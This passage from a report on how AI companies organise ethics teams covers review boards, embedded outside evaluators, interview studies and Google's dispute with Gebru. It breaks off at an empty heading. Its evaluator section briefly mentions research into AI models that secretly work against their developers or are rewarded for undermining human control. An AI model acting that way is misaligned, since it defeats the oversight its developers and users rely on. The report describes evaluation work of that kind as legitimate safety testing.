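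This arrangement has two budgets and two sets of managers. As at Microsoft, the review office's power to stop a product depends on the company's rules. The main danger is that the researchers can publish candid findings about bias in the industry's data, while the files on Sony's own cameras, games and phones remain in the Ethics Office. If the researchers can't use those files, the public gets good general research but learns little about the company that funded it.

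### Committees and boards

A committee usually has little budget, because its members draw their salaries from other departments. It meets on a schedule or when a decision about a product is needed. Committees vary more in power than any other form of ethics team.

Google's review was unusually strong on paper. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* describes four steps, which the hiring software would go through roughly like this:

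1. A product team asks for advice, or the reviewers notice the software among the company's upcoming projects. They pick out the principles that apply.
2. They weigh the likely benefits and harms, consult colleagues in fields such as privacy and fairness, and look at precedents from earlier cases.
3. They recommend tests and changes. If necessary, they also consult trusted outsiders, such as human rights experts.
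4. They decide whether Google should go ahead. If the decision could affect several products, a council of senior executives makes it, and the result can become a new precedent.

When there are precedents, a manager who wants an exception has to explain why this case differs from the last one, which makes it harder to abandon earlier decisions quietly. But executives with products to sell made the largest decisions, and the reviewers could only apply the principles Google gave them. Google rewrote those principles in February 2025 and removed its list of uses it would not pursue, which had included weapons. By then Google was describing a more general system of launch requirements, checks after release, and "leadership reviews", in which executives with expertise in responsible AI assess the test results before making a launch decision.

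Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science at companies, government agencies, universities and nonprofits. Eight of them described a review board at their organisation. Three of the boards, including the only one in the technology sector, had no decision-making power. Both boards in finance had to approve a model by consensus.

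Boards were more likely to have power when their members had time set aside for the work. All three boards on which membership was part of someone's job could make decisions, while three of the five volunteer boards could not. One interviewee said it was hard to get timely work from volunteers because the board came second to their main job. Eight boards are too few to prove much, but the pattern makes sense because a company that assigns paid hours to a board has probably decided that the board matters.

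The interviewees also struggled to define success. One health-sector board counted the problems it caught before release, which is a reasonable measure. One in finance pointed to a lack of public failures. A board could achieve that by preventing failures or by hiding them, and its members would have little reason to welcome a colleague's critical paper.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

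In the newest arrangement, employees of another organisation work inside the company. Until recently, outside testers often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that this is too late for the most serious risks, because a company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and a dangerous model could do harm in that time. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testers can't learn that from the model alone.

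In October 2026 Anthropic gave this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI and has also examined OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received workspace and company equipment. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive findings. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't itself publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors.

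Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR relies on donations, so it should easily meet that standard. Anthropic also named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, but Accenture's independence is harder to judge because it announced a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

OpenAI followed with a more limited version. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, a lab that studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewards a model for undermining human control. Their access is "scoped", meaning it covers agreed areas.

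In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily. But he argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

Apollo did win one important right, which is to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Readers of the final report may never suspect that a company has hidden a finding, but they can allow for the gap if the evaluator is free to tell them where it is. Every agreement that lets a company remove findings should include that right.

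Evaluators have no direct power to stop a launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to try to verify or disprove. A company could claim, for instance, that its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. A specific claim is much harder to defend once disproved, but a developer could avoid making claims it expects evaluators to disprove.

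### The six forms side by side

The table gives the usual pattern for each form. Several entries generalise from a few companies, and individual teams can differ.

| Form | Who funds it | Whom it reports to | When it sees a product | What it can stop | What it may publish | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded specialists | The product division | Product managers | During planning | Little, except by persuasion | Technical notes | They adopt the division's priorities |
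| Central office | Headquarters | Senior executives | At a required review | A launch, if executives back it | Standards, totals, selected cases | Reviews become form-filling |
| Separate research group | A research budget | A research head or founder | Often after release | Nothing | Full papers, with approval | Managers block or ignore its work |
| Research group with review office | A laboratory and headquarters | Two sets of managers | The office during planning, the researchers later | The same as a central office | General research | Candid findings stay in the office |
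| Committee or board | Its members' departments | Executives or directors | At meetings or before launch | Anything from nothing to every launch | Usually nothing | Members lack time or authority |
| Outside evaluator | Donors or client fees | Its own directors | During training, if the contract allows | Nothing directly | Its conclusions, minus redactions | The company narrows or ends its access |

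### Access to decisions and freedom to criticise

The teams that see a product earliest tend to have the least freedom to criticise it. Mitchell told VentureBeat that this was "one of the fundamental tensions" in the field.

Access to internal work can make it harder for ethics specialists to criticise their employer publicly. Frank reviews need confidentiality. If a specialist published the worst test results for a company's hiring software, the next team would probably wait until the last moment to invite a specialist in. Access also makes specialists responsible for decisions, so a reviewer who approved the software in March and criticised it in June would be criticising their own judgement. Executives also worry more about criticism from someone with access, because outsiders are more likely to believe it.

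Gebru leaned towards independence after her experience at Google, but she saw that a company could point to its independent researchers as proof that it cares about ethics, then ignore them. She had found it useful to work closely with product teams on some projects and at a distance on others. She wanted companies to have people working in each way, but said "there's no real independence anywhere".

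Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests that access and criticism are more compatible than they look. METR's staff use Anthropic's internal tools and will still publish their conclusions. They can do this because Anthropic doesn't decide their pay or promotion, and because both sides agreed in advance what must stay secret. The conflict therefore seems to come more from the employer's control over a critic's career than from access. But Anthropic can still decline to invite METR back, which gives an evaluator that wants to return a reason to soften its criticism.

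Whether an embedded specialist or a researcher who can publish matters more depends on the harm. The specialist can probably get a mistake in hiring software's training data corrected before it harms any applicant. If the only remedy is to withdraw a profitable product, the specialist will probably lose the argument, and the researcher may be the only person able to affect the outcome. Companies have good reason to pay for the specialist but much less reason to protect the researcher.

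### What auditors, compliance officers and public editors have

Other industries have long employed people to find fault with their employer, and have developed ways to protect them.

In a large company, internal auditors are the closest comparison to an AI ethics team. Many firms, especially banks, divide responsibility for risk into "three lines". The people who run a business manage its risks. Specialists in risk and compliance set rules and check that the business follows them. Internal auditors then check the work of both groups and report to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee. Under the profession's standards, the board approves the auditors' budget and decides whether to appoint or remove their head, so an executive who gets a bad report can't respond by closing the audit department. Hadley and colleagues suggest that industries already used to this model may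 find it easier to extend it to AI.

Embedded specialists belong to the first line and central offices mostly to the second. They generally lack a board that controls their budget and protects their leader. Microsoft's responsible-AI staff have regular contact with directors, which is valuable, but an audit committee also has a say over the auditor's job. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could play this part. Its members have no financial stake in the company, and it chooses some of the directors and wrote the closing commentary in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). The Anthropic Institute would be considerably more secure if the trust could veto the removal of its head.

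Even independent auditors write for directors, who may keep the report private. A board-protected AI team could likewise be very frank inside the company without telling the public anything.

Compliance officers get much of their power from the law. Under European data protection law, a company may not tell its data protection officer how to carry out the role's tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. In the United States, only the board of a mutual fund can remove the fund's chief compliance officer, who must also meet the independent directors without management at least once a year. When these officers object to something, they can usually cite a rule and a regulator that enforces it.

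AI ethics staff seldom have that backing. The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems, including hiring software, but doesn't require companies to appoint an equivalent protected officer. Such a post would help most where the law is already specific, and less when someone is worried about a harm that no rule yet describes. Much of the best-known AI ethics research has been about harms of that kind.

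Newspapers' public editors were free to criticise their employer publicly, a freedom that auditors and compliance officers lack. They investigated readers' complaints and published their criticism in the paper itself. *The New York Times* created the post in 2003, after one of its reporters, Jayson Blair, invented and plagiarised stories. The first public editor, Daniel Okrent, had a fixed term of 18 months, and the paper's editors could not change his conclusions. He couldn't stop an article from being published, but he could criticise it without anyone's approval. Almost no AI ethics team has a guaranteed right to publish, and few of their leaders have a fixed term that would discourage managers from punishing them for what they publish.

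The protection lasted only as long as the owners wanted it. *The Washington Post* ended its similar role in 2013. The *Times* ended its own in 2017, when its publisher argued that readers on social media had become the paper's watchdogs.

An AI company could hire a public editor on the same terms, and the salary would be tiny compared with the cost of training a model. But Okrent mostly judged articles that anyone could read, while a public editor at an AI company would need to see unreleased models, internal test results and security flaws. The company would almost certainly ask to check each column for secrets before it was published.

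## How do the team and the company come to expect different things?

Open disagreement between an AI ethics team and its employer usually develops over time. The company hires people known for their research, leaves their authority undefined, and rewards their colleagues for launching products. The team learns to get things done through personal contacts and careful wording. Then its research concerns a product that the company badly wants to sell, somebody raises an objection late, and each side thinks the other has broken their agreement.

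Interview studies support the middle of this account well, from the team's vague authority to its late objection. The evidence about hiring and the final falling-out is more indirect, largely because of whom the researchers interviewed.

### Who took part in the research

Most of the evidence comes from four interview studies. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews from late 2019, when many companies were just starting this work. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, by Sanna Ali and three colleagues, combines interviews with about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. The other two studies, one by Ahlawat and colleagues and one by Wang and colleagues, use interviews from 2023, when companies were hurrying to put generative AI into their products.

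| Study | Interviews | Who took part | Gaps and interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26, at 19 organisations | People working on responsible AI in product, legal, policy and other jobs, 21 of them in the US | No pure researchers; authors worked at Accenture, Spotify and the Partnership on AI |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Mostly current or former ethics workers, plus four people in other machine-learning jobs | Many refusals; one author worked at Google |
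| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26, at 8 companies | Engineers, product managers and applied researchers in the US | No pure researchers, lawyers or policy staff |
| Wang and colleagues | 16, at 13 companies | Mostly scientists and engineers | Only four managers or executives; two authors worked for a company in the field |

These findings come from small groups of volunteers. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined to take part because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or company lawyers had advised against it. The findings could overstate the problems if people with complaints were more willing to talk, or understate them if the people with the worst experiences had signed the strictest agreements.

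Because the interviewees are anonymous, readers can't tell whether the same person appears in more than one study. Some overlap is possible, since the profession is small, the samples are mostly American, and all four groups of researchers found some interviewees by asking earlier ones for names. The agreement between the studies is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it looks.

Nearly everyone who describes senior managers in these studies works under them. The researchers who worked in the industry probably won people's trust more easily, but they may have been less critical of companies like their own.

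### Hiring people for their research

Google recruited researchers with public reputations. Such a researcher may reasonably take a job offer as a sign that the company will accept unwelcome results.

It is hard to say how common this is, because two of the four studies left out people who did only research, the group most likely to fit the description. Of the 15 people in Rakova and colleagues' study with official responsible-AI jobs, eight came from outside the company and seven moved from other jobs inside it, most often in project management. A former project manager probably never expected to publish criticism of the company, so members of the same team can have quite different ideas of the job before any executive gets involved.

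People who come from research now have two audiences, their academic colleagues and their managers. One interviewee told Rakova and colleagues that problems with a particular product may not have enough research merit to publish, and that privacy rules may keep the data out of a paper. A researcher may have nothing to show academic colleagues after a year of fixing hiring software, or nothing to show a manager after a year of work on a paper.

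### Leaving the mandate vague

Neither side has much reason to settle the terms of the role at the start. The company can announce a team without deciding which launches the team may stop. One participant in Wang and colleagues' study said some executives avoid acting on responsible AI because they don't want to set a precedent that people will hold them to later. An undefined role also gives the new employee freedom. Most of the people with official jobs in Rakova and colleagues' study said they benefited from being able to shape the role themselves.

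Vagueness may help. Rakova and colleagues cite research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan on corporate privacy work, which found that unclear rules made companies rely on their privacy professionals' judgement, which gave those professionals power. Ahlawat and colleagues cite a gloomier account by the legal scholar Ari Waldman, in which vague privacy laws let companies' own lawyers and consultants decide what the law meant. Both could be right, since the effect of a vague rule depends greatly on who interprets it when money is at stake, and in AI ethics that person is usually a product manager.

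Suppose the company that makes the hiring software tells a new employee to "make sure our products are fair". She may think this lets her stop an unfair product, or write about it if her manager overrules her. Her manager may mean only that she should run tests and give advice. They could work together happily for two years without noticing the difference.

The day-to-day effects show up sooner. One interviewee told Rakova and colleagues that they kept facing the question "Whose job is this?" after raising algorithmic fairness at work. An applied scientist at a company with relatively established practices told Ahlawat and colleagues that their team had a different level of access, staffing and priority on each of its last few projects.

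### Policies that don't change the product

Organisation theorists call a gap between what an organisation announces and what it does "decoupling". John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in 1977. Ali and colleagues give the example of a school whose head introduces a new way of teaching but rarely visits classrooms to see whether the teachers follow it. In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell drew attention to another kind of gap, in which people follow a policy faithfully but it does little to achieve its purpose.

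The hiring software could have either problem. If the company promises fairness tests and nobody runs them, its practice doesn't match its policy. If staff run every test, record the gap between men and women, and release the software anyway, they have followed the policy but women are no better off.

Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to a failure in which everyone follows the policy but little improves. Bromley and Powell expected this failure where results are hard to measure and where people inside an organisation champion an outside cause. Both conditions apply to AI ethics work. One participant in Ahlawat and colleagues' study was on a team that had built a fairness measure into the company's standard system for testing product changes. The participant said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

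Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. Ali and colleagues interviewed Siva (a pseudonym), a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. Siva said that each product team had its own standards, that the company reviewed launches, and that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised Siva's part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

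The same researchers asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms whether their company had an AI ethics team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. This was an informal check on a tiny sample, but it suggests how executives could sincerely believe they had dealt with AI ethics by creating a team that few product managers knew about.

### Rewarding launches

Employees learn what a company wants more clearly from whom it promotes than from its stated principles. According to Ali and colleagues, technology companies tend to judge staff by their contribution to a few central targets, such as revenue or monthly users. A product manager who delays a launch to test for bias may miss those targets. If the test prevents a harm, nobody gets credit, because the harm never occurred. One former ethics worker said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team"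 when the team gets in the way of a launch.

Ethics staff often respond by looking for numbers of their own. A doctoral student whom Ali and colleagues call James interned at a company that made its money by keeping users engaged. His team had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by letting harmful material spread than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. Other ethics workers gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, and the engineers asked whether 80 or 85 per cent was a pass, a question that often had no good answer.

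A company can reasonably ask for evidence before it gives up revenue. But the companies in these accounts seem to have demanded much more proof that a delay was necessary than that a launch was safe.

People who do this work without an ethics job are also poorly rewarded for it. In Rakova and colleagues' study, 11 of the 26 interviewees worked on responsible AI in their own time. One said many volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance evaluations. Most interviewees said their company judged them on whether their work brought in revenue.

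Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf call the people responsible for this work "ethics owners". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021) offered the term as a way to think about responsibility in organisations. In a 2019 paper with danah boyd, Moss and Metcalf argued that ethics owners have to work against three ideas common in technology companies: that technology can solve most problems, that the most able people rise to the top, and that markets should decide. The later interviews contain good examples of each.

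- Some managers wanted "magic" from responsible-AI staff, Rakova and colleagues report, meaning an easy technical solution that might not exist.
- Product teams sometimes made their own decisions about ethics without asking the ethics team, because they thought they knew their systems best.
- One of Wang and colleagues' participants, who worked in finance, doubted that any company would care much about fairness until it started to cost money.

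An ethics researcher who publishes a paper with no fix, questions a successful engineer's judgement, and proposes giving up sales offends against all three.

### Getting things done through friends

Ethics staff who can't give orders have to persuade people. An ethics worker whom Ali and colleagues call Dave used to find out which member of a product team had the most influence, then make sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. Another, Ayesha, said she had to ration her messages to engineers carefully, because she needed their help but was not supposed to take up much of their time.

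Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants ran workshops or presentations about AI ethics, and the contacts they made led to useful projects. But the workshops took time away from finding and fixing harms. The product teams that agreed to cooperate were often those whose members already cared about ethics and had time to spare, and these may not have been the teams that most needed help.

Companies also destroy these contacts by accident when they reorganise, which may leave an ethics team without the one product manager who responded to it. Technology firms reorganise often, partly because their managers like to adjust teams the way engineers adjust software. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and couldn't find out what earlier staff had already tried.

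Public criticism is riskier for ethics researchers who rely on personal influence. A friendly engineer may stop answering messages after a researcher publishes a paper that embarrasses the company. A researcher who falls out with a manager also has difficulty moving elsewhere in the company because, as one of Wang and colleagues' participants pointed out, there is often only one responsible-AI team.

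### Putting ethics into business terms

People in this position learn to describe a harm as something their listener already worries about. Kate, a doctoral student who had done ethics work at several companies, told Ali and colleagues that she rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product."

Ahlawat and colleagues' participants presented harms as legal risks or product faults, and they also took advantage of public crises. For the hiring software, they might warn that rejected women could sue, that the software was missing good candidates, or that a journalist had already started asking questions.

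The legal argument was the most effective. One participant said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, executives who disagree will give way. Some companies had whole teams working on documentation or on fairness in ad delivery because of the law. The quality argument is more pleasant to hear. One of Wang and colleagues' participants used it with a team that wanted as much data as possible, and persuaded the team to make its system more transparent by arguing that people would share more with a system they understood.

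A crisis briefly gives ethics staff unusual power. An engineer who worked on misinformation told Ahlawat and colleagues that product teams cooperated more during elections and public unrest. During one such period, the engineer built a method for distinguishing types of sensitive content, which later grew into a broader project.

Many of the ethics staff in Ahlawat and colleagues' study didn't think they were disguising anything, because they equated ethical AI with a product that works equally well for everyone. They have a point, because hiring software that overlooks qualified women is bad at finding good candidates.

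The approach fails when a harm is legal, profitable and out of the news. A product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that if there was no legal risk in the near future and fairness would clearly hurt the product, there was "virtually no way" to get the work started. The approach also works poorly for harms to small groups. An engineer wanted to promote better local content about civic life, but the team that owned the product objected that there was too little of it to affect the team's main targets.

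Defining a problem in business terms sometimes leads to the wrong solution. A company that worries about offensive output may block words that describe people's identities. This protects the company from embarrassing headlines, but it also prevents the product from mentioning some groups. One participant called this a harm in itself. Another had worked on explaining AI systems to users until their team moved to legal compliance. They said the team was now doing the right thing for the company but not for the people who would use its products.

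Translating ethical concerns into business terms also hides the disagreement about what the team is for. An ethics specialist may spend three years telling product managers that fairness is a kind of quality, while privately thinking of this as a tactic. The managers have no reason to doubt that she means it. If she then publishes a paper arguing that nobody should build the product, her colleagues will be hearing a view she has always held for the first time.

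### What academic colleagues think

The compromises that win changes inside a company can damage an ethics researcher's standing outside it. Rakova and colleagues observed that people who achieve something in industry may do so in ways that don't meet the wider research community's expectations. They also saw people in large companies reject practical methods that others had proposed. They made these observations in their paper's introduction and did not test them in the interviews.

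Ahlawat and colleagues describe a similar position as "soft resistance", a phrase from Richmond Wong's research on designers. Outsiders may find the staff's tactics feeble, while colleagues inside the company think of them as radicals. One of Wang and colleagues' participants defended this approach: "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel." The participant thought a team that demanded too much would be ignored.

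There is better evidence that outsiders distrust the documents that ethics teams produce. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024) interviewed 19 people with experience of AI regulation or advocacy and showed them completed examples of company documentation, drawn from a list that included Google's Model Cards. The participants thought such documents were valuable, but feared that companies would document models they were proud of instead of the riskiest ones, and would leave users responsible for avoiding harm. All three researchers had links to Microsoft at the time, which if anything makes these findings more credible. But the participants came from law and advocacy groups, so the study isn't evidence of what academic computer scientists think of former colleagues.

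Academics who suspect that a company's fixes are superficial are sometimes right. One participant in Ahlawat and colleagues' study estimated that product teams choose a quick patch nine times out of ten when responsible-AI staff are not involved. Another company hurriedly compiled a list of blocked words before presenting a new product, and the list broke other systems.

Still, an academic who refuses every compromise won't find out what it takes to get a product changed. One participant told Wang and colleagues that companies' software often makes it much easier to correct a model's output than to retrain the model, because retraining needs the cooperation of many more teams. A reviewer who didn't know this might think that correcting the output showed a lack of ambition.

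The distrust could make public criticism more attractive to someone who joined the company with an academic reputation. A frank paper can show former colleagues that the company has not bought the author's silence. None of the four studies tested this, but it would help explain why a researcher might insist on publishing something that an in-house specialist would settle privately.

### The research moves closer to the product

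Companies can easily tolerate a critical paper about a technology they don't sell. The same paper becomes a commercial problem if the technology turns into their most important product, even though the researchers have done nothing different. Google's dispute with its ethics researchers over language models is the best-known example.

None of these studies followed a single research group through such a change, so the interviews show only part of it. Ahlawat and colleagues' participants described companies racing to add generative AI to their products without a matching investment in ethics. One manager at a company working on new AI systems tried to track when other teams would release theirs, but the teams sometimes kept the dates secret, which makes it hard to negotiate over what must happen before a launch.

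When a technology attracts attention, concern about it can grow even as ethics staff lose influence. One participant in Wang and colleagues' study said that generative AI had made more people see why responsible AI mattered, but had given the business side even more momentum.

An applied scientist described an example of the resulting conflict to Ahlawat and colleagues. The scientist's team had tested a generative AI product for possible harms and wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers. The product team refused because it considered the ability to handle them one of the product's most exciting selling points, but it eventually accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system.

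### The objection arrives late

Many ethics reviews happen when a product is nearly finished. The ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed had good experiences when product teams consulted them while still choosing an idea. More often, teams came to them after training the model. By then the engineers were almost done and their managers had promised a date, so even sensible objections irritated them.

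The usual advice to start earlier is hard to follow when most models are never used. A participant who worked at a large financial company told Wang and colleagues that thousands of teams there were working on thousands of models, and that 80 per cent of the models never went into use. An ethics specialist who joined every project at the beginning would spend most of their time on products that are never released, but waiting to see which models will be used usually means joining late.

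A formal review doesn't necessarily solve this. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures joined the work on an important launch three months before the date. Speaking to Ahlawat and colleagues, the scientist recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," and being instructed to do their best in the time available.

Some teams have found workable compromises. One of Wang and colleagues' participants persuaded product teams to postpone a launch by a fixed number of weeks, during which they had to show they were working on the problem. The teams accepted because they knew when the delay would end. Others agreed to fix the most serious faults first and leave the rest for later releases. This is sensible for minor faults, but it means some users encounter problems the company already knows about. Two of Ahlawat and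 colleagues' participants said staff had known before release about faults in generative AI products that later made the news.

### Who broke the agreement?

An ethics worker may understandably feel that the company hired them to find harms, then treated their findings as an obstacle. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left after realising that if a serious problem appeared around a launch, he would have to be the whistleblower, without protection or the seniority to make the decision. Ali and colleagues call this the "individualization of risk", because a company with no reliable way to stop a harmful product leaves individuals to speak up and suffer the consequences.

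Many interviewees said the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were also more likely to feel they had to speak. Several mentioned what had happened to Gebru. Ayesha, who is Black, said having experienced discrimination made the work feel different. She also described hostile responses that she could not shut down, because her job depended on staying diplomatic.

The company's side is much less well documented. Ahlawat and colleagues heard about product teams who resented ethics staff for telling them what was right on their own platform. A manager who paid for the team, gave it access to unreleased products and never promised it a veto could feel betrayed when one of its members used that access to criticise the company. This account of the company's side is mostly a reconstruction, because the studies include so few executives.

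Not every ethics worker feels cheated. Many of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants thought their job was to supply good information, and several seemed content for product managers to make the decision. The scientist who lost the argument over the generative AI feature was frustrated when teams gave up ethics for speed, but still thought those teams should have the final say. People with this view are unlikely to end up in a public dispute, which is more likely when someone who expects independence works for a manager who expects advice.

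The obvious remedy is for the team and the company to write down what they have agreed. Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at a machine-learning conference where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several wanted people at many levels to have the power to stop an AI system, and wanted the company to respect that decision whatever the commercial cost. Their support is unsurprising because the participants were already interested in responsible AI, and few companies would accept such a rule. But even a company's written refusal would help someone decide whether to take a job on the team.

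### Has anything changed since 2023?

Companies have become more organised, but their incentives seem much the same. In Ali and colleagues' study, only a small minority of interviewees described a formal ethics review. Deng and colleagues, drawing on studies up to August 2025, describe a later move towards formal procedures, including compulsory checklists and internal audits at some companies. They also cite Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

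This probably means that fewer companies now ignore their own policies, but it is less clear whether following the policies changes the products. Deng and colleagues compare this with American employers' response to anti-discrimination law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman showed that employers set up formal procedures, which courts came to accept as evidence of good conduct, even where employers had hardly changed how they treated workers. AI companies could do the same, particularly if regulators ask for documents and never check what happened as a result.

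Two newer studies suggest that pressure from leaders still matters most. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) combined interviews with a survey of product managers working on generative AI. Where leaders were committed to responsible AI, the odds that a manager had taken a given precaution were 1.94 to 4.42 times as high as they were without that support. The survey can't prove that the leaders caused the difference, since conscientious managers may choose to work for such leaders. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports that practitioners in a range of jobs and industries still described workplaces that put speed and measurable results ahead of ethical reflection, which is close to what Rakova and colleagues heard in 2019.

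The largest gap in the research concerns the companies at the centre of the recent disputes. Deng and colleagues found that most studies dealt with older kinds of AI, and they called for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Only three of the papers they reviewed involved observing people at work. Safety researchers at those companies may well have more influence than the people in these studies, because their work is so closely related to what their employers build. They may also face greater pressure to launch. Most of what outsiders know about these researchers comes from journalists, the companies themselves, and people who have quarrelled with their employer.

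## What happened when Google's ethics researchers criticised large language models?

By 2020 Google's Ethical AI group, which had about a dozen members, had a good record of fixing products as well as criticising them. It had helped to change Gmail's Smart Reply and to limit Google's face recognition service. Product teams often had no engineers to spare for safeguards, so Mitchell sometimes wrote the code herself, according to Simonite.

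The group's most widely copied work was the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each model with a one- or two-page document. A card lists who built the model, what they built it for, and which uses they advise against. It also describes the data and gives separate test results for different groups of people, including combinations such as Black women. The paper illustrates the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories, so the judges saw no discrimination. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so a Black woman could get neither job.

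Mitchell and colleagues wrote that companies could adopt model cards without revealing private information or secret training methods. Her team chose the name because it sounded neutral. OpenAI published a card for its language model GPT-3. *What's documented in AI* (2024) analysed 32,000 cards and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model.

Google was more nervous about research on its technology's faults. Mitchell's first paper at the company was about making smile detectors work well for people of different races and genders. She chose smiles partly because people like them, but she still had to attend rounds of meetings with lawyers. Even so, her group had more freedom than Google's other responsible-AI teams, which worked more closely with the business. Mitchell and Gebru both reported to Samy Bengio, a senior researcher they came to consider an ally.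 They also persuaded executives to let them hire sociologists and anthropologists.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

A language model is a program that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. In October 2019 Google showed journalists how a model called BERT was improving its search engine. OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 followed in June 2020 and could write fluent essays and computer code. That September Gebru asked the linguist Emily Bender whether she had written anything about the ethics of these models. She had not, so they began a paper with Mitchell, three other members of the Google team and one of Bender's students.

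Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, used existing research rather than new experiments to ask whether language models could become too big. They began with energy. One study had estimated that a single training procedure, which included a computationally intensive automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. Training BERT once took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. They also asked who bears the environmental harm, pointing out that people in the Maldives may lose their homes to rising seas, but nobody was building models of this size for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

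They also argued that a huge collection of text is not necessarily representative. OpenAI gathered the training data for GPT-2, an earlier model, by following links posted on Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can make the problem worse. The makers of one large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them about sex, which would also have removed pages written by and for LGBTQ people. Bender and colleagues wrote that developers who collect more text than anyone can describe take on "documentation debt", and proposed that they collect only as much as they can afford to document.

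"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that researchers were wasting effort on models that scored well on tests of language understanding but had no access to what words mean. This argument has held up less well than the other three, because larger models proved useful for far more than those tests.

The title comes from the last argument. A stochastic parrot repeats language according to statistical patterns, without reference to its meaning, but readers find meaning in fluent text anyway. People can use such text to deceive others, and accidental errors can be just as convincing. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* cites an example from the draft, in which Facebook's software mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" in 2017 and the police arrested him.

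"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommended that developers weigh the environmental and financial costs before starting, pay for careful data selection, check their plans against the needs of the people affected, and look for methods that don't depend on ever larger models. These are mitigations, but most of them would have slowed down work that Google wanted to speed up.

### From draft to departure

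Gebru didn't hide the paper from Google. The main events of late 2020 were as follows.

- In the early autumn, Gebru told Google's communications department about the project. She also mentioned it to Marian Croak, an engineering executive on an internal review council, who asked for a copy. In October she told Jeff Dean, who replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it".
- On 7 October she submitted the paper for internal review, and Google approved it a day later, according to Vice. VentureBeat (2020) dated the first approval to September. Nearly 30 colleagues assessed the draft.
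- Around 20 November, Megan Kacholia, the vice-president above Bengio, called Gebru to a meeting at about two and a half hours' notice. Kacholia ordered her to retract the paper or remove the names of its Google authors by 27 November.
- On 26 November, which was Thanksgiving, Bengio read Gebru a list of objections. Kacholia had told him not to send it to her.
- On 27 November Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page response and asked how she could revise the paper instead of withdrawing it.
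- On 30 November Kacholia asked her to confirm that she would comply.
- On 1 December Gebru sent two emails, one offering Kacholia a deal and the other criticising Google to a list of colleagues.
- On 2 December Kacholia rejected the deal and ended her employment.

Gebru took notes while Bengio read the document aloud. By her account, it contained no specific edits. It included complaints that the paper treated its subject "casually" and was too bleak, and a claim that Google had "engineered" its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described.

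In her email to Kacholia, Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had made sure her team was stable.

The other email, which Platformer published in full, went to an internal list for women and their allies in Google Brain, the laboratory that housed the Ethical AI group. Most of it was about diversity. Gebru wrote that only about 14 per cent of the organisation's hires that year were women, and that Bengio had reached 39 per cent despite having "zero incentive" to do so. She told colleagues to stop writing documents about the problem, because nobody would act on them, and to think about outside pressure, for example from Congress. She also described the order to retract the paper and accused Google of silencing marginalised people.

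### Did Gebru resign?

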